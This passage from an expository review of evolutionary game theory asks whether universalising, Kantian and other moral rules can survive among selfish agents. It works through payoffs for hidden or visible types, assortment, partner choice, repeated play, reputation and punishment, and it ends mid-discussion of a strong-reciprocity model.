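Universalising-or-selfish agents cooperate less often than the others, but there are so many more of them that the population cooperates more overall. For these three rules, the conflict that Studtmann and colleagues describe therefore applies to each agent's behaviour but not to the population's total cooperation.

Agents can cooperate often but with the wrong partners. Universalising-or-selfish agents cooperate in every prisoner's dilemma with a selfish partner, but in only half of the dilemmas they play with each other. Much of their cooperation therefore goes to partners who always defect.

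The rule with the highest average earnings depends on who else is present. Someone who could choose a rule for everybody and keep out all newcomers would pick the universalising-or-utilitarian one, but the choice would not last without that power.

### Which stable moralities improve welfare?

Avataneo and colleagues similarly ask whether the moral principles that pass their stricter test improve welfare. They count a principle as improving welfare if two of its followers can do better than two selfish agents do in their best symmetric equilibrium, meaning the best equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. By this standard, only prisoner's dilemmas and hawk-dove games leave room for improvement. In a stag hunt, two selfish agents can already reach the best outcome by both hunting stag.

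Much of the benefit that Studtmann and colleagues find in universalising comes from stag hunts in which selfish agents fail to coordinate on hunting stag. Avataneo and colleagues assume the best case for selfish agents, which rules out this benefit.

In prisoner's dilemmas, a stable principle must lead its followers to cooperate fully with each other and to defect against a newcomer who might defect. The universalising-or-selfish rule does neither. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The rule's followers then average about 2.4 against each other instead of 3, and a selfish newcomer gets 5 against each of them. The rule succeeds across the random games only because few of them are prisoner's dilemmas.

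Avataneo and colleagues also imagine a designer who teaches children moral principles and wants those principles to survive later competition. The designer could teach a different principle for each kind of game but needs only one, because either fairness or loyalty can achieve every welfare improvement that any stable principle can.

Whether a principle is stable also depends on its strength. Avataneo and colleagues use the term "moral overdrive" for a moral motive that remains stable however strong it becomes, even when it overwhelms material payoffs. They prove that this never happens in a game where the principle improves welfare. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, only one size of moral bonus is stable. A principle lasts if it doesn't put its followers at a disadvantage against newcomers. Improving welfare doesn't guarantee that, so, as they point out, it isn't what makes a principle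 stable.

The universalising-or-utilitarian rule brings a population close to the highest possible earnings, but its followers are too generous to agents who don't share it. The universalising-or-selfish rule has a milder form of the same weakness, and the random games show how large its effect is. Suppose its followers defected against selfish partners in prisoner's dilemmas and changed nothing else. They would earn 37.7 from selfish agents, who earn only 27.8 from each other, so they could still enter a selfish population. Selfish agents would earn 37.2 from them, less than the 39.5 that followers earn from each other. Selfishness would then have no advantage at any population share, and the amended rule would take over completely. However, its followers would have to recognise a selfish partner before acting.

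## Does a moral rule survive if agents cannot tell whom they face?

A moral rule usually doesn't survive if agents cannot tell whom they face. The population shares calculated so far, except those in Laslier's stag hunt, assume that agents know which rule their partner follows. If rules are hidden and matching is random, a selfish agent earns at least as much as a moral one in every game. This result is the main objection to the claim that moral rules can persist among selfish agents, and its proof is short.

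### Why hidden types favour selfishness

Take any game with payoffs A, B, C and D, and let p be the probability that an agent drawn at random from the population takes action 1. Under random matching, moral and selfish agents are equally likely to meet any given partner. If rules are hidden, the partner can't treat the two types differently. Both types therefore face the same p, and

- action 1 earns pA + (1 − p)B
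- action 2 earns pC + (1 − p)D.

A selfish agent takes whichever action earns the higher material payoff. A moral agent takes one of the same two actions or randomises between them, so it can't earn more, and it earns as much only if its choice also maximises its material payoff. Since this is true in every game, it is true on average over any set of games, and no rule can meet the entry condition.

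In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, if a share p of potential partners cooperate, a cooperator earns 3p and a defector earns 1 + 4p, so a cooperator always earns at least 1 less. Being allowed to act selfishly doesn't help a rare moral agent. An agent with the universalising-or-selfish rule values cooperation at 3 on the universalising principle and defection at 1 + 4p on the selfish one, so it defects only if more than half of its potential partners cooperate. Among selfish agents, who defect, it cooperates every time and earns nothing.

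In hawk-dove, universalising and selfish agents can earn the same. Suppose dove earns 2 against dove and 0 against hawk, while hawk earns 4 against dove and −1 against hawk. The two strategies then earn the same when agents play dove in a third of all encounters. Universalising agents always play dove. If they make up 20 per cent of the population, selfish agents bring the total to a third by playing dove one time in six, and everyone earns 2/3. If universalising agents make up half of the population, all the selfish agents play hawk and earn 1.5, while the universalising agents earn 1. The universalising share then falls towards a third. Below a third, selection favours neither type, so the universalising share can shrink by chance. If prisoner's dilemmas also occur occasionally, universalising agents earn strictly less than selfish ones and die out.

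In the random games used by Studtmann and colleagues, cooperating in prisoner's dilemmas lowers a universalising agent's payoff by 0.033 per game on average, whatever its partner does. When agents cannot tell each other's types, universalising agents therefore trail selfish agents by at least that much, whatever their share of the population.

A rare universalising agent can lose more than this, because selfish partners in coordination games no longer know to match its action and instead play as they would with each other. If selfish agents are equally likely to have settled on each of the three equilibria, they average 22.2 in these games, while the universalising agent averages 4.4, down from 60 when types are visible. Anti-coordination games don't change the comparison, because selfish agents who can't tell partners apart play the mixed equilibrium, where both actions earn the same. A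 universalising agent entering a selfish population therefore loses 7.8 per game, whereas it gained 5.6 when types were visible.

The proof assumes that selfish agents already know p. In Laslier's stag hunt, Kantians spread only while selfish agents were still learning which action had the highest payoff. The proof also depends on random matching. If moral agents meet each other more often than they would by chance, they face more cooperative partners than selfish agents do. This is how moral agents survive in Alger and Weibull's *Homo Moralis*, even though types are hidden.

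### A rule that universalises only with its own kind

Curry and Roemer study populations of Kantian optimisers and Nash optimisers, who are selfish. In both games they analyse, Kantians take over if agents can see each other's types and lose if they can't.

When types are visible, their Kantian universalises only with other Kantians and plays the Nash equilibrium with a Nash optimiser. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two Kantians cooperate and earn 3 each. In every other pair, both players defect and earn 1 each. If Kantians make up a share x of the population, they average 1 + 2x and Nash optimisers average 1, so Kantians spread from any share above zero.

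The table compares this conditional rule with the unconditional universalising rule, which ignores the partner's type. The comparison for the random games is based on the assumptions that the conditional agent universalises with its own kind and otherwise behaves as a selfish agent would, and that all equilibria are equally likely.

| Games | Universalises with | w(M,M) | w(M,S) | w(S,M) | w(S,S) | Outcome with visible types |
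|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Everyone | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Dies out |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Its own kind | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Takes over |
| Random games | Everyone | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 27.8 | 25% of population |
| Random games | Its own kind | 33.3 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 27.8 | Takes over |

In the random games, the unconditional agent earns 5.6 more from each encounter with a selfish partner than the conditional agent does, but it also raises the partner's earnings by 22.2, from 27.8 to 50. Once the unconditional rule is common, selfish agents receive this benefit in most of their encounters, which keeps the moral share at 25 per cent.

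The conditional rule spreads slowly at first because its followers have an advantage only when they meet each other, so the first few are hardly better off than selfish agents. In the random games, it takes over only if selfish pairs earn less than 33.3. If selfish pairs coordinated well enough to earn 40, as they do under the most favourable assumption considered earlier, the conditional agents would die out.

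Curry and Roemer's other game is the random dictator game, in which chance picks one of two people to divide a good between them. A Nash optimiser who is picked keeps everything, while two Kantians split the good equally. The total is the same either way, but each extra amount is worth less than the one before, so half for certain is better than an even chance of all or nothing. If the good has size 1 and an amount y is worth 2√y, the equal split is worth about 1.41 to each person and the gamble is worth 1. Kantians who recognise each other therefore do better and take over the population.

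If types are hidden, a Kantian has to choose one action for all partners. Curry and Roemer assume that it expects other Kantians to change their actions as it does and Nash optimisers to keep theirs fixed. In the random dictator game, with the same valuation, a Kantian keeps 80 per cent of the good when half the population is Kantian, and 99 per cent when a tenth of the population is. Both types receive the same on average when their partner divides the good, but Nash optimisers keep more when they divide it themselves, so the Kantian share of the population falls.

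In the prisoner's dilemma with hidden types, a Kantian always cooperates if Kantians make up at least half the population. As their share x falls below half, the probability that they cooperate drops to 2 − 1/(2x), which is 75 per cent at a share of 40 per cent and zero at a share of 25 per cent. Their share keeps shrinking as long as they cooperate at all. Curry and Roemer state that the Kantians go extinct, but their proof also allows some to survive. Once Kantians have stopped cooperating, they earn the same as everyone else, so up to a quarter of the population could go on holding a Kantian rule that never affects what they do.

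### How much do agents need to see?

Economists have proved similar results for preferences of any kind, moral or not. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2001 that if preferences are hidden, the population's behaviour must settle on a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Ok and Vega-Redondo, in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (2001), studied a society that divides into subgroups to interact. If there are many subgroups, a population that cares only about material payoffs can resist a few newcomers with other preferences in essentially any standard environment. In a large set of environments, purely material preferences prevail from any starting point.

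Ely and Yilankaya's result restricts what agents do more than what they value. A preference can survive if it leads to the same actions as selfishness, as with Kantians who no longer cooperate. But a moral rule can't persist if it keeps making its holders act in ways that lower their own payoffs.

When players can see each other's preferences, the conclusion is almost the opposite. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that in almost every game of the type they study, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some amount of distortion benefits the player. The earlier fishing example, where a person earns (10 − y/2)x − x² from an effort of x when the other puts in y, shows why. Two selfish people each put in 4 and earn 16. If one of them puts in 4.1 instead and the other doesn't react, that person's earnings fall by only 0.01, because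 small departures from the best choice hardly matter. But if the other can see that this person is inclined to fish harder, the other cuts back from 4 to 3.975, which adds about 0.05 to this person's earnings, more than the 0.01 lost by fishing harder.

The theorem rules out a population that converges on pure payoff maximisation, but it doesn't favour morality in particular. In the fishing example, spite is the profitable distortion and a small amount of altruism would be harmful. The theorem requires actions that can vary continuously, like fishing effort, so it doesn't apply to games with two actions. Heifetz and colleagues give one example in which the population still doesn't converge on pure payoff maximisation when agents observe each other's preferences with some error.

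Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) covered the cases in between with a model in which an agent sees its partner's preferences with a fixed probability and otherwise knows only how common each type is. Wang and Wu (2026) summarise the results in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*. If agents always see each other's preferences, only efficient behaviour can be stable, which in the prisoner's dilemma above means mutual cooperation, whereas if they never do, self-interested behaviour is robust. Both results hold approximately when the probability is close to one or zero.

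Even a small chance of recognition can destabilise mutual defection. Suppose a few newcomers enter a population of defectors. Each newcomer has a probability v of recognising another newcomer, cooperates if it does, and defects otherwise. Newcomers earn 1 against defectors, as defectors do against each other. When two newcomers meet, each earns 1 + 3v − v² on average, which is 1.29 if v is 10 per cent, so newcomers have an advantage whenever v is above zero. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, construct a similar example with players from separate populations, where mutual defection is also unstable at any positive probability of observing preferences.

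Mistaken recognition does much more damage than missed recognition. Suppose that newcomers always recognise each other but also mistake a defector for one of their own with probability e. Each mistake costs them 1, and they make most of their mistakes when they are rare, because nearly every partner is then a defector. They have an advantage only if their share of the population is above

e / (2 − 3e),

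which is about 6 per cent when e is 10 per cent. If e is one half or more, they can't gain ground at any share. Tu and Juang cite a 2017 result by Pardo that points the same way: if what agents see of each other's preferences is noisy enough, equilibria such as mutual defection become stable again.

An unconditional universaliser needs its partner to recognise it, but doesn't need to know anything about its partner. Suppose that selfish agents recognise it with probability v and otherwise take it for another selfish agent. Suppose also that selfish pairs are equally likely to play each equilibrium in coordination games and play the mixed one in anti-coordination games. In the random games, a rare universaliser then gains 11.1 per encounter when its partner recognises it and loses 7.8 when its partner doesn't, so it can enter the population if v is above 7/17, about 41 per cent. If selfish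 pairs always reach the better equilibrium in coordination games, the gain falls to 1.7 and the loss to 3.3, so recognition has to succeed two thirds of the time.

The universalising rule can therefore survive even when agents often cannot tell whom they face, but it requires far more recognition than conditional cooperation without mistakes. Agents who follow the universalising rule lose payoff in every prisoner's dilemma with a selfish partner, and their gains from being recognised in other games must make up for that loss.

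### Can selfish agents fake the signal?

Agents might recognise each other's rules through a visible sign, such as Robson's secret handshake. Such a sign can move a population permanently from hunting hare to hunting stag. But Robson concludes in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) that the better outcome can last only temporarily in the prisoner's dilemma.

The handshake fails there because it makes its users easy to exploit. At first they earn 3 from each other and 1 from defectors, so they spread. A selfish mutant that gives the same signal and then defects earns 5 from each of them. As such mutants multiply, the signal no longer shows that an agent will cooperate, and those who rely on it earn less than ordinary defectors. Curry and Roemer accept that the same thing would happen to their Kantians, and call the handshake a short-run solution.

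Each collapse of cooperation leaves a population of defectors, which a new signal can invade. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya model mutants who give up some payoff for the ability to signal before each round. They find that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time, even in the limit where mutations become extremely rare. So imitation may cause a population to alternate between cooperation and defection, with no stable share of cooperators.

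A selfish agent can profit from looking like an unconditional universaliser, even though universalisers themselves treat everyone alike and no signal can fool them. Selfish partners treat a rare impostor as they would a real universaliser, so they hunt stag with it in coordination games, while it defects in prisoner's dilemmas. In the random games, the impostor earns 36.7 from a selfish partner who takes it for a universaliser, compared with 33.3 for a real one. As impostors become common, selfish partners can infer less about what an agent will do from its looking like a universaliser.

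Punishment could make faking less attractive, but it is hard to apply to a conditional rule. In Curry and Roemer's model, a Kantian is supposed to defect against a Nash optimiser, so an onlooker who sees someone defect can't tell whether that person deserves punishment. They suggest that signals could help. A player who gave the Kantian signal, received it in return and then defected couldn't claim to have taken the partner for a Nash optimiser. Such punishment requires onlookers and later consequences, which a one-off encounter between strangers lacks.

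Agents may also learn about a partner by meeting it repeatedly. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton use this possibility to defend the assumption of visible preferences in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. They cite earlier theorems showing that, under certain conditions, players who update their beliefs over many meetings come to predict each other accurately. In a large population with random matching, however, two agents rarely meet twice, so they would have to learn from each other's reputations.

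In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. They quote Robson and Larry Samuelson's objection that the signs we use to read each other's feelings, such as a tightening of the lips, also evolved, and that mimicry is common among animals and people. A model that assumes honest signs therefore leaves out part of what selection acts on.

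In Heller and Mohlin's model, each agent has both preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. Higher levels subtract more from an agent's fitness but give it some chance of deceiving agents at lower levels. A successful deceiver sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If neither agent deceives the other, both see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

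Suppose that everyone in such a population cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. A deceiver gains 2 by defecting against a partner who expects cooperation. If the ability to deceive costs 0.5 and works on 20 per cent of partners, it brings in 0.4 on average and isn't worth having. If it works on 30 per cent, it brings in 0.6 and deceivers can spread. In general, Heller and Mohlin prove that cooperation can be stable here if and only if

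gain from defecting ≤ cost of deception / probability that it succeeds,

where the right side uses whichever level of sophistication gives the lowest ratio. A stable cooperative population contains no capable deceivers, because the ability would bring no benefit that covers its cost.

The preferences that support this cooperation are conditional. In Heller and Mohlin's proof, agents are indifferent between cooperating with a cooperator and punishing it, but strictly prefer to punish anyone who doesn't cooperate. Avataneo and colleagues found the same indifference in their stricter test, where the moral bonus for mutual cooperation had to exactly equal the gain from defecting.

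When deception is too easy for cooperation to last, universal defection isn't stable either. Heller and Mohlin prove that in almost all games, only the behaviour with the highest total payoff can be stable, so the prisoner's dilemma then has no stable state. Their model assumes that equally sophisticated agents see each other's preferences perfectly and can't deceive each other, so newcomers in a population of defectors can recognise each other and cooperate. This is a strong assumption, and the result would not hold if equally sophisticated agents couldn't read each other's preferences.

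### What if it is costly to respond to each partner?

An agent gains little from recognising a partner's rule if it can't adjust its behaviour in response, and adjusting may itself put the agent at a disadvantage. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this disadvantage in agents who care about their partners' payoffs, whether out of altruism or spite. Their agents can all see each other's strategies, so the model separates the disadvantage of adjusting from the problem of not knowing a partner's type.

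They first add agents who always take the same action. Such agents remove the advantage of preferences that work by changing what a partner does. In the fishing example, a spiteful person earned slightly more than 16 because the other person cut back. Against someone who always puts in an effort of 4, the spiteful person puts in 4.5 and earns 15.75, while a selfish person would earn 16.

Without complexity costs, several strategies can persist in the model, including selfish and other-regarding ones, but none is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. If agents play only one game and working out a best response has even an arbitrarily small cost, the only stable strategy is to take the selfish equilibrium action every time and ignore the partner.

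The result can change if agents play several games, because an agent that relies on fixed actions needs a separate one for each game. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations that play two games, often one in which each player's action helps the other and one in which it hurts the other. When the penalty for each additional action or preference setting was large enough, the population usually settled on a single preference for both games. When the helpful and harmful games were equally common and equally strong, that preference was somewhat altruistic. A harmful game much stronger than the helpful one could make the population strongly spiteful, even if it made up a small proportion of encounters. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that the required penalties may look unrealistically large compared with the fixed penalty for being able to optimise.

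Penalizing complexity also makes the secret handshake less effective. An agent that uses it has to behave one way with its own kind and another way with everyone else, which takes more computation than always playing the selfish equilibrium. In the single-game model, a lone handshaker in a selfish population is penalized for this extra computation and gets no benefit, so it can't spread.

DiGiovanni and colleagues don't model universalising agents, but penalties of this kind could favour them over selfish ones. A universalising agent only compares A with D, so it needs no information about anyone else. A selfish agent has to find out what its partners are likely to do in coordination and anti-coordination games. With hidden types, a rare universalising agent gets 7.8 less per game than selfish agents if selfish agents are equally likely to have settled on each equilibrium in coordination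 games. It could therefore enter the population if gathering this information reduced selfish agents' payoffs by more than 7.8 per game on average. Selfish agents have a dominant action in half of the random games and don't need the information there, so the reduction would have to exceed 15.6 in each of the other games.

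## What can sustain a moral rule when types are hidden or prisoner's dilemmas are common?

With hidden types and random matching, a moral rule that reduces its holders' payoffs at all loses to selfishness. Even with visible types, the universalising rule can't enter a selfish population once prisoner's dilemmas make up about a fifth of encounters. Both results assume that strangers meet at random, play one game and never hear of each other again. Moral agents do better if they meet each other more often than they would by chance, if they can choose their partners, or if their behaviour in one encounter affects how others treat them later.

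### Assortment

Assortment, written σ, is the extra probability that an agent meets someone who follows its own rule. When moral agents make up a share x of the population, a moral agent meets another moral agent with probability σ + (1 − σ)x, while a selfish agent meets a moral one with probability (1 − σ)x. Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Evolution leads to Kantian morality*, expect some assortment in practice because people mostly deal with others who are close to them in place, language or culture, and tend to pick up their values from people nearby.

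In the helping game, an agent can pay a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. Suppose that moral agents always help and selfish agents never do. Moral agents then pay c more per encounter, but their chance of receiving help is higher by σ, which is worth σb. They spread whenever

σb > c.

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, σ has to exceed one third. The condition doesn't depend on the share x, so helpers replace selfish agents completely when σ is above one third. Helpers don't need to know anything about their partners, because they help everyone. William Hamilton's rule for altruism among relatives has the same form. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives it as r > c/b, where r is the genetic relatedness of the two individuals.

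In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector, so cooperators lose some of their advantage as they spread. They can enter once σ exceeds one third and take over once it reaches one half. Between those values, they settle at a share of (3σ − 1)/(1 − σ) of the population, which is one third when σ is 0.4.

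In the random games with visible types, a universalising agent earns the same from either kind of partner, so assortment doesn't change its earnings. It does reduce what selfish agents earn, because they meet fewer universalisers. The two types still earn the same when a quarter of a selfish agent's partners are universalisers, and setting (1 − σ)x equal to 1/4 gives a stable universalising share of

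1 / [4(1 − σ)],

which is 50 per cent when σ is one half and reaches the whole population when σ is three quarters.

The table adds the universalising-or-selfish rule and the highest frequency of prisoner's dilemmas at which universalisers can still enter. It assumes that all equilibria are equally likely.

| σ | Universalising share | Universalising-or-selfish share | Prisoner's dilemmas must be below (universalising rule) |
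|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 71% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 95% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | no limit |
| 0.75 | 100% | 100% | no limit |

The universalising-or-selfish rule needs much less assortment to take over, about 0.28, because selfish agents gain little advantage when matched with its followers. Once σ reaches one half, pure universalisers can enter however common prisoner's dilemmas are, because they meet enough cooperators to offset their losses to defectors.

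Assortment can also make up for hidden types. A universaliser earns as much from its own kind as from a selfish partner who recognises it, so the minimum probability of meeting its own kind is the same as the minimum probability of being recognised under random matching. Under the same assumptions about equilibria as before, a rare universaliser can therefore enter the population if σ, its probability of meeting its own kind, exceeds about 41 per cent.

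### How much universalising does selection favour?

Universalisers might do better by giving their own payoff some weight. Alger and Weibull's homo moralis can mix the two motives in any proportion. If π(x,y) is the material payoff from doing x while the partner does y, homo moralis chooses x to maximise

(1 − κ)·π(x,y) + κ·π(x,x).

The weight κ runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a pure universaliser. When types are hidden, the stable weight equals σ.

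To see why, take a population in which everyone does x*. A rare newcomer who does x meets its own kind with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so it earns (1 − σ)·π(x,x*) + σ·π(x,x) on average. Residents with κ = σ already choose x* to maximise this expression, so a newcomer can't earn more by doing anything else.

In the earlier two-person public goods game, each person receives the total of both contributions minus half the square of their own. Homo moralis contributes 1 + κ. If σ is one quarter, the stable contribution is 1.25, and everyone earns about 1.72. A selfish newcomer contributes 1 and earns about 1.69. A newcomer who is a pure universaliser contributes 2 and earns only about 1.44, so too much morality also lowers earnings.

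Alger and Weibull extended the theorem to larger groups, partly to find out whether moral motives can survive only in small ones. In a public goods game with n players whose types are independent of each other, the stable contribution satisfies

[1 + (n − 1)σ] × marginal benefit to each person = marginal cost to the contributor.

With five people, a σ of one quarter and the same payoffs as before, each person contributes 2. Selfish people would each contribute 1, and the group would do best if everyone contributed 5. Moral motives can therefore survive in larger groups too.

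The theorem assumes that agents know how common each type is, but not which type they are facing. If there is any assortment, selfish agents can't remain dominant, although types that act like homo moralis can coexist with it. Under random matching, assortment (σ) is zero and homo moralis is simply selfish. The theorem therefore explains morality among people who tend to meet others of their own type, but not how a moral rule could persist under random matching.

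### A counterexample and a rival

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, found that the theorem is false as Alger and Weibull stated it in 2013. In their counterexample, two people benefit mainly from the larger of their two efforts, and each pays the square of their own. Effort x against effort y earns

2^(7/4)·(x⁴ + y⁴)^(1/4) − x².

When σ is one half, homo moralis exerts an effort of 1.5 and earns 3.75. A newcomer who chooses between efforts of 1.45 and 1.55 by coin toss earns 3.75124. The newcomer gains because two people's efforts may differ, which helps in a game where the larger effort matters most.

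Considering only newcomers whose utility is concave in their own action fixes the error. This rules out a newcomer that is indifferent between two effort levels but prefers either to anything in between. Akdeniz and colleagues call the error relatively minor.

Their objection to the theorem's restriction to symmetric behaviour is more serious. Suppose each person receives four times the larger of the two efforts, minus the square of their own effort, and a coin toss decides who does most of the work. With σ at one half, the homo moralis chosen to work puts in 2. The other still puts in 1, although this adds nothing to what either receives, because it considers what would happen if both did the same. Their average payoff is 5.5.

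Akdeniz and colleagues compare this with ordinary altruists, who value their own payoff plus half of what their partner actually gets. The altruist chosen to work puts in 3 and the other rests. Altruists earn 7.5 among themselves, and a few of them earn 6.5 among homo moralis, so they can invade a homo moralis population, but homo moralis can't invade theirs. Universalisers have the same problem in hawk-dove.

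Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that assortment and hidden preferences explain human morality. Genetic assortment in human groups seems similar to that in other primates, although human groups differ more culturally than genetically. People also behave morally towards unrelated strangers. Their preferences are not very hidden, because people are unusually good at working out what others want.

Assortment also doesn't help if agents compete with the same individuals they cooperate with, because a helper surrounded by helpers earns a lot, but so do its competitors. Akdeniz and colleagues point out that selfishness wins if competition is as assorted as cooperation. The σ in the formulas therefore has to describe who meets whom in the games, while agents compete across a wider population.

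### Choosing partners

Moral agents can come to match with each other if they can leave bad partners. Wang and Wu model a population in which a set of matches is stable only if no two agents would both gain by leaving their partners for each other. Partners can also coordinate, for instance by tossing a coin to decide who takes which role.

Neither selfishness nor a concern for the pair's total payoff is reliably successful in this model. Selfish partners can get stuck in a bad equilibrium, while agents who care only about the total will accept an unfair share of it. One successful type puts the largest total first and its own payoff second. If it gets less than half of that total, it can leave with another agent of its type and split the total evenly. When types are visible, it can therefore count on at least

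half of the largest total payoff available to a pair.

This is 3 in the prisoner's dilemma above, where selfish pairs earn 1. It averages 45.8 over the random games, more than any rule in the simulation by Studtmann and colleagues earns with its own kind.

If types are hidden, this type is no longer guaranteed to succeed. Agents see only labels, and know the mix of types that carry each label. An agent that proposes a new match can't be sure who will accept, and may end up with someone who exploits it. Wang and Wu prove that another type still succeeds. Its members get no utility from partners of other types, and maximise the total payoff with partners of their own type. They have nothing to lose by leaving a partner of another type, so the risk of meeting another such partner doesn't deter them. In every stable outcome, agents then match only with partners who have the same label.

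These agents earn at least as much as any competitor, whatever their share of the population. Selfish agents can earn as much only in games where they too reach the highest total payoff. But when types are hidden, the type that succeeds is moral only towards its own kind. The model also assumes that searching for partners doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, and it describes which matches would last but not how agents find them.

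### Meeting the same partner again

Agents may be matched at random and still play many rounds together. Suppose that two agents play the helping game, and that after each round they play another with probability δ. Both can help in every round. A tit-for-tat player helps first and then copies its partner. An agent that never helps such a partner gains b once, while one that always helps earns b − c in every round. Helping pays better if

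δ > c/b.

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, δ must exceed one third, so partners must play more than one and a half rounds on average. Tit-for-tat players need to remember only their partner's last move and don't need to know the partner's type.

This condition can sustain cooperation but doesn't start it. As in the earlier ten-round game, tit-for-tat spreads only if its initial share of the population is above a threshold, which is now c(1 − δ)/[δ(b − c)], or 5.6 per cent if δ is 0.9. Above that threshold, defectors disappear, but selfish agents can remain, because an agent that cares only about its own payoff and looks ahead will also help a tit-for-tat partner. Repetition therefore supports moral behaviour without favouring moral motives over selfish ones.

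However, selfish agents may not discover the benefits of cooperation on their own. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulates pairs who learn while playing a repeated helping game. Each player has a probability of helping in the first round and four more for later rounds, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A selfish learner tries small random changes to these probabilities and keeps those that raise its own payoff. When helping gave the partner 2 points and took 1 from the helper, only about 6 per cent of selfish pairs ended up cooperating, and most ended up defecting against each other.

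The rival to the selfish learner is a fair learner. It mostly keeps changes that raise the pair's total payoff when both partners earn about the same, and changes that narrow the gap when one is well ahead. Most pairs with at least one fair learner ended up cooperating, even if the other was selfish. The fair learner starts by helping now and then, but comes to base its help on what its partner did, until helping is the selfish partner's most profitable option. The selfish partner then learns to help.

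McAvoy and colleagues put the average payoffs for the four pairings into the replicator equation. Selfish learning wins if learners have fewer than about 20 chances to adjust before selection acts on them. With more than about 60, fair learners take over, even from a starting share of 0.1 per cent. Fair learners meet the entry condition because selfish learners earn so little from each other.

A fair learner has to know both players' payoffs and judge how a change of strategy would affect them, but it doesn't need to know how its partner learns. It needs to care about both the total payoff and fairness, because learners who care only about the total end up helping partners who never help back, while those who care only about fairness often settle for equally low payoffs.

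Selfish learners can survive in games where they already do well together. In some snowdrift games, the total payoff is highest when one player cooperates and the other defects. Selfish pairs often manage this, though the same player gets the worse role every time. Fair learners would take turns, but they would earn no more on average. As in the random games, selfish learners are vulnerable only where they coordinate badly with each other.

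McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer program. In both treatments compared here, people would have earned the most by cooperating in every round. Their cooperation rose from 31 to 85 per cent against a generous program, but stayed at about a third against one that took most of the gains. Selfish learning would have raised cooperation in both cases, so people seem to have given up money to avoid an unfair result.

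### Reputation

If partners never meet again, news of an agent's behaviour can still reach its next partner. In the simplest models, agents help those with a good reputation, and help can persist if

q > c/b,

where q is the probability of knowing a partner's reputation. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, agents must know it more than a third of the time.

How useful a reputation is depends on the norm used to assign it. If everyone who refuses to help gets a bad reputation, then so does an agent that refuses to help a defector, which gives agents less reason to withhold help from defectors. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, searched for norms that avoid such problems across many games. They combined 16 strategies for acting with 65,536 norms for judging others, giving 1,048,576 moral systems. In each system, agents meet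 at random, an observer judges both of them as good or bad, and everyone learns the verdict.

Peña and colleagues tested every system in prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts. For each class of game, they measured how often a system would resist all other strategies if the payoffs were drawn at random from that class. In the main analysis, agents who intend to cooperate fail to do so 2 per cent of the time, and observers assign the wrong reputation 2 per cent of the time.

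A group of 1,024 systems were both highly stable and highly cooperative. In all of them, agents in good standing cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Their norms are also consistent, meaning that as long as the partner follows the strategy, an agent earns a good name if, and only if, it takes the action the strategy prescribes. Under an inconsistent norm, some agents who don't follow the strategy earn a good name at least as often as those who do, so cooperation goes to the wrong agents.

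If errors are very rare, only 256 of these systems are stable in every game tested. Their agents are contrite, meaning they cooperate with everyone while in bad standing. For example, consider a snowdrift game in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 0, and a lone cooperator gets 2 while the defector gets 3.5. When two contrite agents in bad standing meet in this game, both cooperate and get 3.

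- Under the most familiar uncontrite system, both should defect. They get 0, regain their good names and get 3 in the next round. A contrite newcomer cooperates and gets 2. The norm condemns this, so its next partner defects and it gets 2 again. It has earned 4 instead of 3 and can invade.
- Under a contrite system, both should cooperate. They get 3, regain their good names and get 3 again. A newcomer who defects gets 3.5, keeps its bad name and then gets 2. It has earned 5.5 instead of 6 and can't invade.

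The other consistent systems are stable in eight ninths of games, averaged over the three classes. The 256 include only one of the "leading eight", the best-known systems from earlier work on the helping game.

These 256 systems are stable in every prisoner's dilemma tested, so they can persist however common such games are. But a universalising agent would fare badly under their norms, because it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma whatever its partner's standing, and an agent in good standing loses that standing if it cooperates with a partner in bad standing.

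Peña and colleagues cover only games in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff, which excludes many of the anti-coordination games that hold universalisers back. They also assume that everyone agrees on each agent's reputation and judges by the same norm. Their test shows which systems can resist newcomers, but not how such a system could spread among selfish agents. Unconditional defectors can't enter, but an agent that cares only about its own long-run payoff could live in such a population undetected, because following the strategy also maximises that payoff.

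### Punishment

Defectors remain in the model in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025). Its reciprocators play the helping game with random partners. A reciprocator helps any partner if someone helped it in the previous round. Otherwise, it helps partners with a good reputation and punishes those with a bad one, giving up γ of its own payoff to reduce theirs by β. Only agents who follow this whole strategy keep a good reputation.

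If reciprocators make up a share z of the population and all the others are defectors, the reciprocators' advantage is

−(b − c + β + γ)z² + (b − 2c + β + 2γ)z − γ.

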